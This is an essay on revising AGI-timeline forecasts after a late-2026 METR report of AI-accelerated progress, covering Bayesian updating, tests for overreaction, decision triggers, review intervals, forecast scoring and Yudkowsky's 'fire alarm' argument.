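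In April, the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for moving its forecast dates earlier. METR had published a new version of its time horizons, and three new models had continued the fast trend. Partly because of this, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The fourth reason was Kokotajlo's judgement of a single model. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

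### The surprise of November 2026

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the team felt "somewhat more confident" in its forecasts. Less than three months later, METR's report implied that AI had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4%. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who is not on the team, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

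According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the team compared the new figure with *AI 2027* by using its model to reproduce the scenario's rough trend. In that trend, the pace reached 1.7 in about April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implied. On other measures, events were still behind the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

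Lifland and colleagues then re-weighted their model to match METR's figure, although such a large surprise was also a reason to doubt the model. They looked for mistakes in its inputs and structure and named some leading candidates, but called the analysis highly preliminary. They also warned that they had written the post quickly and it might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main result.

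Unknown errors in a model are a reason to widen a forecast at both ends, even before anyone finds them. In August, Lifland had set his own forecast later than the model's, partly because the model might contain such errors. When an error did show up, it was in the opposite direction.

#### Doubting the model and the report

A surprise can mean that the world has changed, that the model was wrong or that the new evidence is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in a model that gave some acceleration a 4% chance, and thought the chance was 30% if the model was wrong, so her overall estimate was 9%. An evaluator would report the acceleration 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Once the evaluator reports it, the chance that it is real rises to 45%, and her confidence in the model falls to 62%. If she had treated the report as certainly correct, her confidence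 in the model would have fallen to 35%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why she should make a large revision and still doubt the report. Some of METR's figures are also easier for outsiders to check than others. 凤凰网 points out that a published curve supports the 1.9-fold growth in benchmark scores. There is much less public evidence that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and the estimate of 1.7 depends on both figures.

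### Replies to the November forecast

Zvi thought the team had moved in the right direction but that some people were going too far, treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. He also thought many of them were correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months, and he asked why anyone had needed three people from METR to confirm it. The criticism is fair to anyone who had ignored the companies' statements, but AI companies have a financial interest in appearing to advance quickly, so it was reasonable to give an outside assessment more weight.

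Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, went further than Lifland and colleagues. Zvi reports that in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

Sceptics were less impressed. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to a company catching up with its rivals. He also calculates that the real tasks AI can complete are less than a hundredth as long as the original *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Garicano and Imas's economic case. They accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last, which suggests that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. If so, automated researchers would gain less from each round of improvement.

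METR's report is also a single source. Within a few weeks, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Christiano all warned of very fast progress, but they were responding largely to that report, so their warnings shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That makes a gross misreading of the data less likely, but he isn't an independent source. A similar assessment of OpenAI or Google would add much more evidence.

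### Whether large revisions discredit forecasting

Revisions alone don't show that a forecaster is bad, since someone who learned a lot and never changed her estimate would be worse. But a careful forecaster doesn't expect her next revision to move her estimate up or down on average. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI arriving "late" at 60%, and the next set of results will move it either up to 75% or down to 40%. She must then give the increase a probability of about 57%, so that her possible future estimates average 60%.

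Some researchers at AI companies kept saying that automated AI research was near, and in April the AI Futures Project counted this as weak evidence that it was. The team reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some did expect it must count slightly in favour.

The team has moved its dates both earlier and later, as we would expect if it was not systematically slow to react to evidence. Most of the revisions were also small compared with its stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a change of a year or two in his median did not contradict his earlier forecast. The November revision was more serious because it came from an observation that was almost impossible under the model.

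The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a test for revisions that are too large or too frequent. If a forecaster starts with a probability *p* and updates correctly until she learns the answer, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to

*p* × (1 − *p*).

If a forecaster starts at 50%, the squared changes in her estimate should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question is resolved. That is equivalent to 25 changes of ten percentage points, or about six changes of twenty. If she moves by twenty points every month for a year, her total is 0.48, so she has probably been overreacting.

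In August, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If he now gave it 80%, the squared change would be 0.09, a bit more than a third of the expected total of 0.25. A single revision of that size is unremarkable. If he went back to 50% in the spring and up to 80% again in the summer, the three squared changes would add up to 0.27, which is more than the expected total, and his critics would have a point.

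How often results beat expectations also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how its author revised a forecast after several strong models. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above expectations, but the author changed the forecast only a little, because some models are bound to be large jumps. When Opus 4.6 then beat the raised expectations too, the author made a larger revision. If results are independent and each has a one in five chance of being that high, the chance of two in a row is one in 25.

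### Triggers

People find it hard to judge calmly what a dramatic result means when they have just seen it. An organisation can do some of that thinking beforehand by setting triggers, which are observations that will prompt a stated change of plan. Karnofsky has promoted a similar idea for AI developers, called "if-then commitments". For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must already have safeguards that stop users from getting that help.

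A useful trigger specifies what to observe, what result counts, what happens then and who has to do it. In spring 2026, Todd listed five things to watch over the following three months:

- the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos
- whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the ECI
- whether Anthropic's revenue would stay on its faster trend
- better estimates of uplift
- whether the price of computing power would keep rising

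He expected something like AGI in three to four years if existing trends merely continued, but thought an acceleration could bring it in one to two. An organisation using his list would still need to add thresholds, actions and names. The table shows how someone running the slow plan might fill these in, with thresholds invented for illustration.

| Observation | Threshold | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
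| METR's 50% time horizon | One working month (167 hours) before April 2027 | Re-estimate the chance of "late" within two weeks | Research lead |
| Outside assessment of a second AI company | AI-driven progress at 1.5 times the earlier pace or more | Sign no contract longer than a year until the board has reviewed the slow plan | Finance director |
| Length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI | Less than one doubling in a year | Consider moving more money into the slow plan | Programme director |

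METR's latest doubling time implies a one-month horizon by about July 2027. Reaching it then would be no reason to revise the forecast, so the table uses an earlier date. The last row would move the plan towards later dates. It is included because an organisation that sets triggers only for faster progress will revise only towards earlier dates.

The organisation can also calculate how strong the evidence must be. Suppose it puts the chance of "late" at 60%, and the break-even chance of "late" is 40%. The odds of "early" to "late" then have to rise from 2:3 to 3:2, so the observation must be at least 2.25 times as likely in the early case as in the late one. A weaker observation can justify revisiting the forecast but not automatically changing the plan.

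### How often to review

Some evidence won't match any trigger, so the organisation also needs regular reviews. The time between reviews should be shorter than the time in which new evidence could change its decision.

Suppose the chance of "late" is 60%, the break-even probability is 40%, and the estimate has never fallen by more than ten percentage points in a quarter. At that rate, the estimate would take at least six months to fall to the break-even point. If it takes two months to wind down one plan and start the other, the organisation has about four months to notice the decline. Reviewing the estimate every three months is therefore frequent enough, but every six months isn't.

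Future revisions might be larger than any past one. If the estimate could fall by twenty points in one quarter, the same calculation gives only one month between reviews. Few organisations want to reconsider their strategy every month, so it makes sense to review quarterly and set triggers for extra reviews.

In August, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030. An organisation that accepted his forecast would have put the chance of a date more than four years away at roughly 50%. That was above the break-even point, so it should have chosen the slow plan. By 10 November, his forecast favoured the quick plan. An organisation that reviewed its plans every January would have spent the weeks until its next review hiring for the wrong plan.

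The break-even probability also needs recalculating at each review. An organisation two years into a four-year plan only needs AGI not to arrive in the next two years, and it can't recover the money it has already spent, whether it continues or stops. A forecast that would have ruled out starting the plan may therefore not justify stopping it.

### Keeping a record

Forecasters need a record of their earlier forecasts to tell whether their revisions are improvements. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a good example of such a record. In January, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. She also recorded that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she had gone higher because recent progress might be faster.

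By early March, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she already thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. By November, the figure was about a working week, close to her 80th percentile. Because she had published percentiles, readers can see that this was a moderate miss, the kind that should happen about one time in five.

A vague forecast can't be scored like this. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6% and gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. But it had to supply a precise definition before anyone could test the claim. It also said that intermediate predictions from Anthropic would have helped, because they could show well before the deadline whether events were on course.

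A simple way to score a forecast on a yes-or-no question is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

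The organisation should also choose its scoring method in advance. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they averaged over categories of prediction and found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Taking the median over individual predictions instead gave 84%. An event that the scenario sets in April 2027 would happen in May 2028 at the first pace and around the end of August 2027 at the second. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained why they preferred the first method, but a forecaster who chooses after seeing both results can too easily pick the more flattering one.

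### When triggers fail

A trigger for revising the estimate has all the faults of the measure it uses. For his first indicator, Todd estimated that an 80% time horizon of six hours for Claude Mythos would amount to six months of progress in two months. METR's result in May was just over three hours, so a trigger set at six hours would not have fired. But METR later concluded that progress at Anthropic had been accelerating since October 2025.

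Triggers can also fire too late. METR published its assessment about a year after the acceleration began. To allow for such delays, an organisation can set the threshold well below the level it is worried about. Suppose it needs nine months to prepare for AI with a one-year time horizon (2,000 working hours), and measurements appear three months late. AI must then cross the threshold twelve months before it reaches that horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in twelve months, so the threshold should be about 200 hours. If METR's tasks can't reliably measure a horizon that long, the organisation needs a different trigger.

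People may also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic denied in August that it had reached its own threshold for extra precautions, then accepted in November that it had. Zvi reports that between those dates Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. When a threshold is this hard to measure, a developer can delay the precautions for months while sincerely believing that it is keeping its promise. It would be safer to act once the plausible range includes the threshold, and to let someone outside the company make that judgement.

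OpenAI has since reported crossing a threshold of its own. According to therandomarchivist's personal blog *2027*, the company's documentation for its newest Astra model on 17 November rated it "High" for AI self-improvement. In *AI #197*, Zvi found the same model more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. Both descriptions could be accurate, so an organisation has to check that a company's threshold concerns the capability the organisation's plan depends on.

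#### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close will never get one. He cited a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors sat in the room and ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that the main function of a fire alarm is to make it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but people who react to smoke risk looking foolish.

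Yudkowsky thought that AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, although the panel had been confident that AGI was decades away. He expected that people could still say after each new achievement that AGI was far off, until it was too late to prepare.

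METR's report came closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. It led several well-known forecasters to revise their dates within days, and made it easier for others to say they were worried. But the same report did not convince Naam and the economists that an intelligence explosion was near. Even Anthropic's threshold, which was set in advance, led to months of disagreement. This supports Yudkowsky's narrower claim that no single observation will convince everyone.

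An organisation can partly avoid this problem by agreeing on a rule in advance, because its staff can then follow the rule without waiting for the rest of the world to agree. Someone who calls a review because a published number has passed 200 hours runs little risk of looking foolish. This is much harder to arrange for measures that need many companies or governments to act together, such as a pause in AI development, because they would first have to agree on the number.
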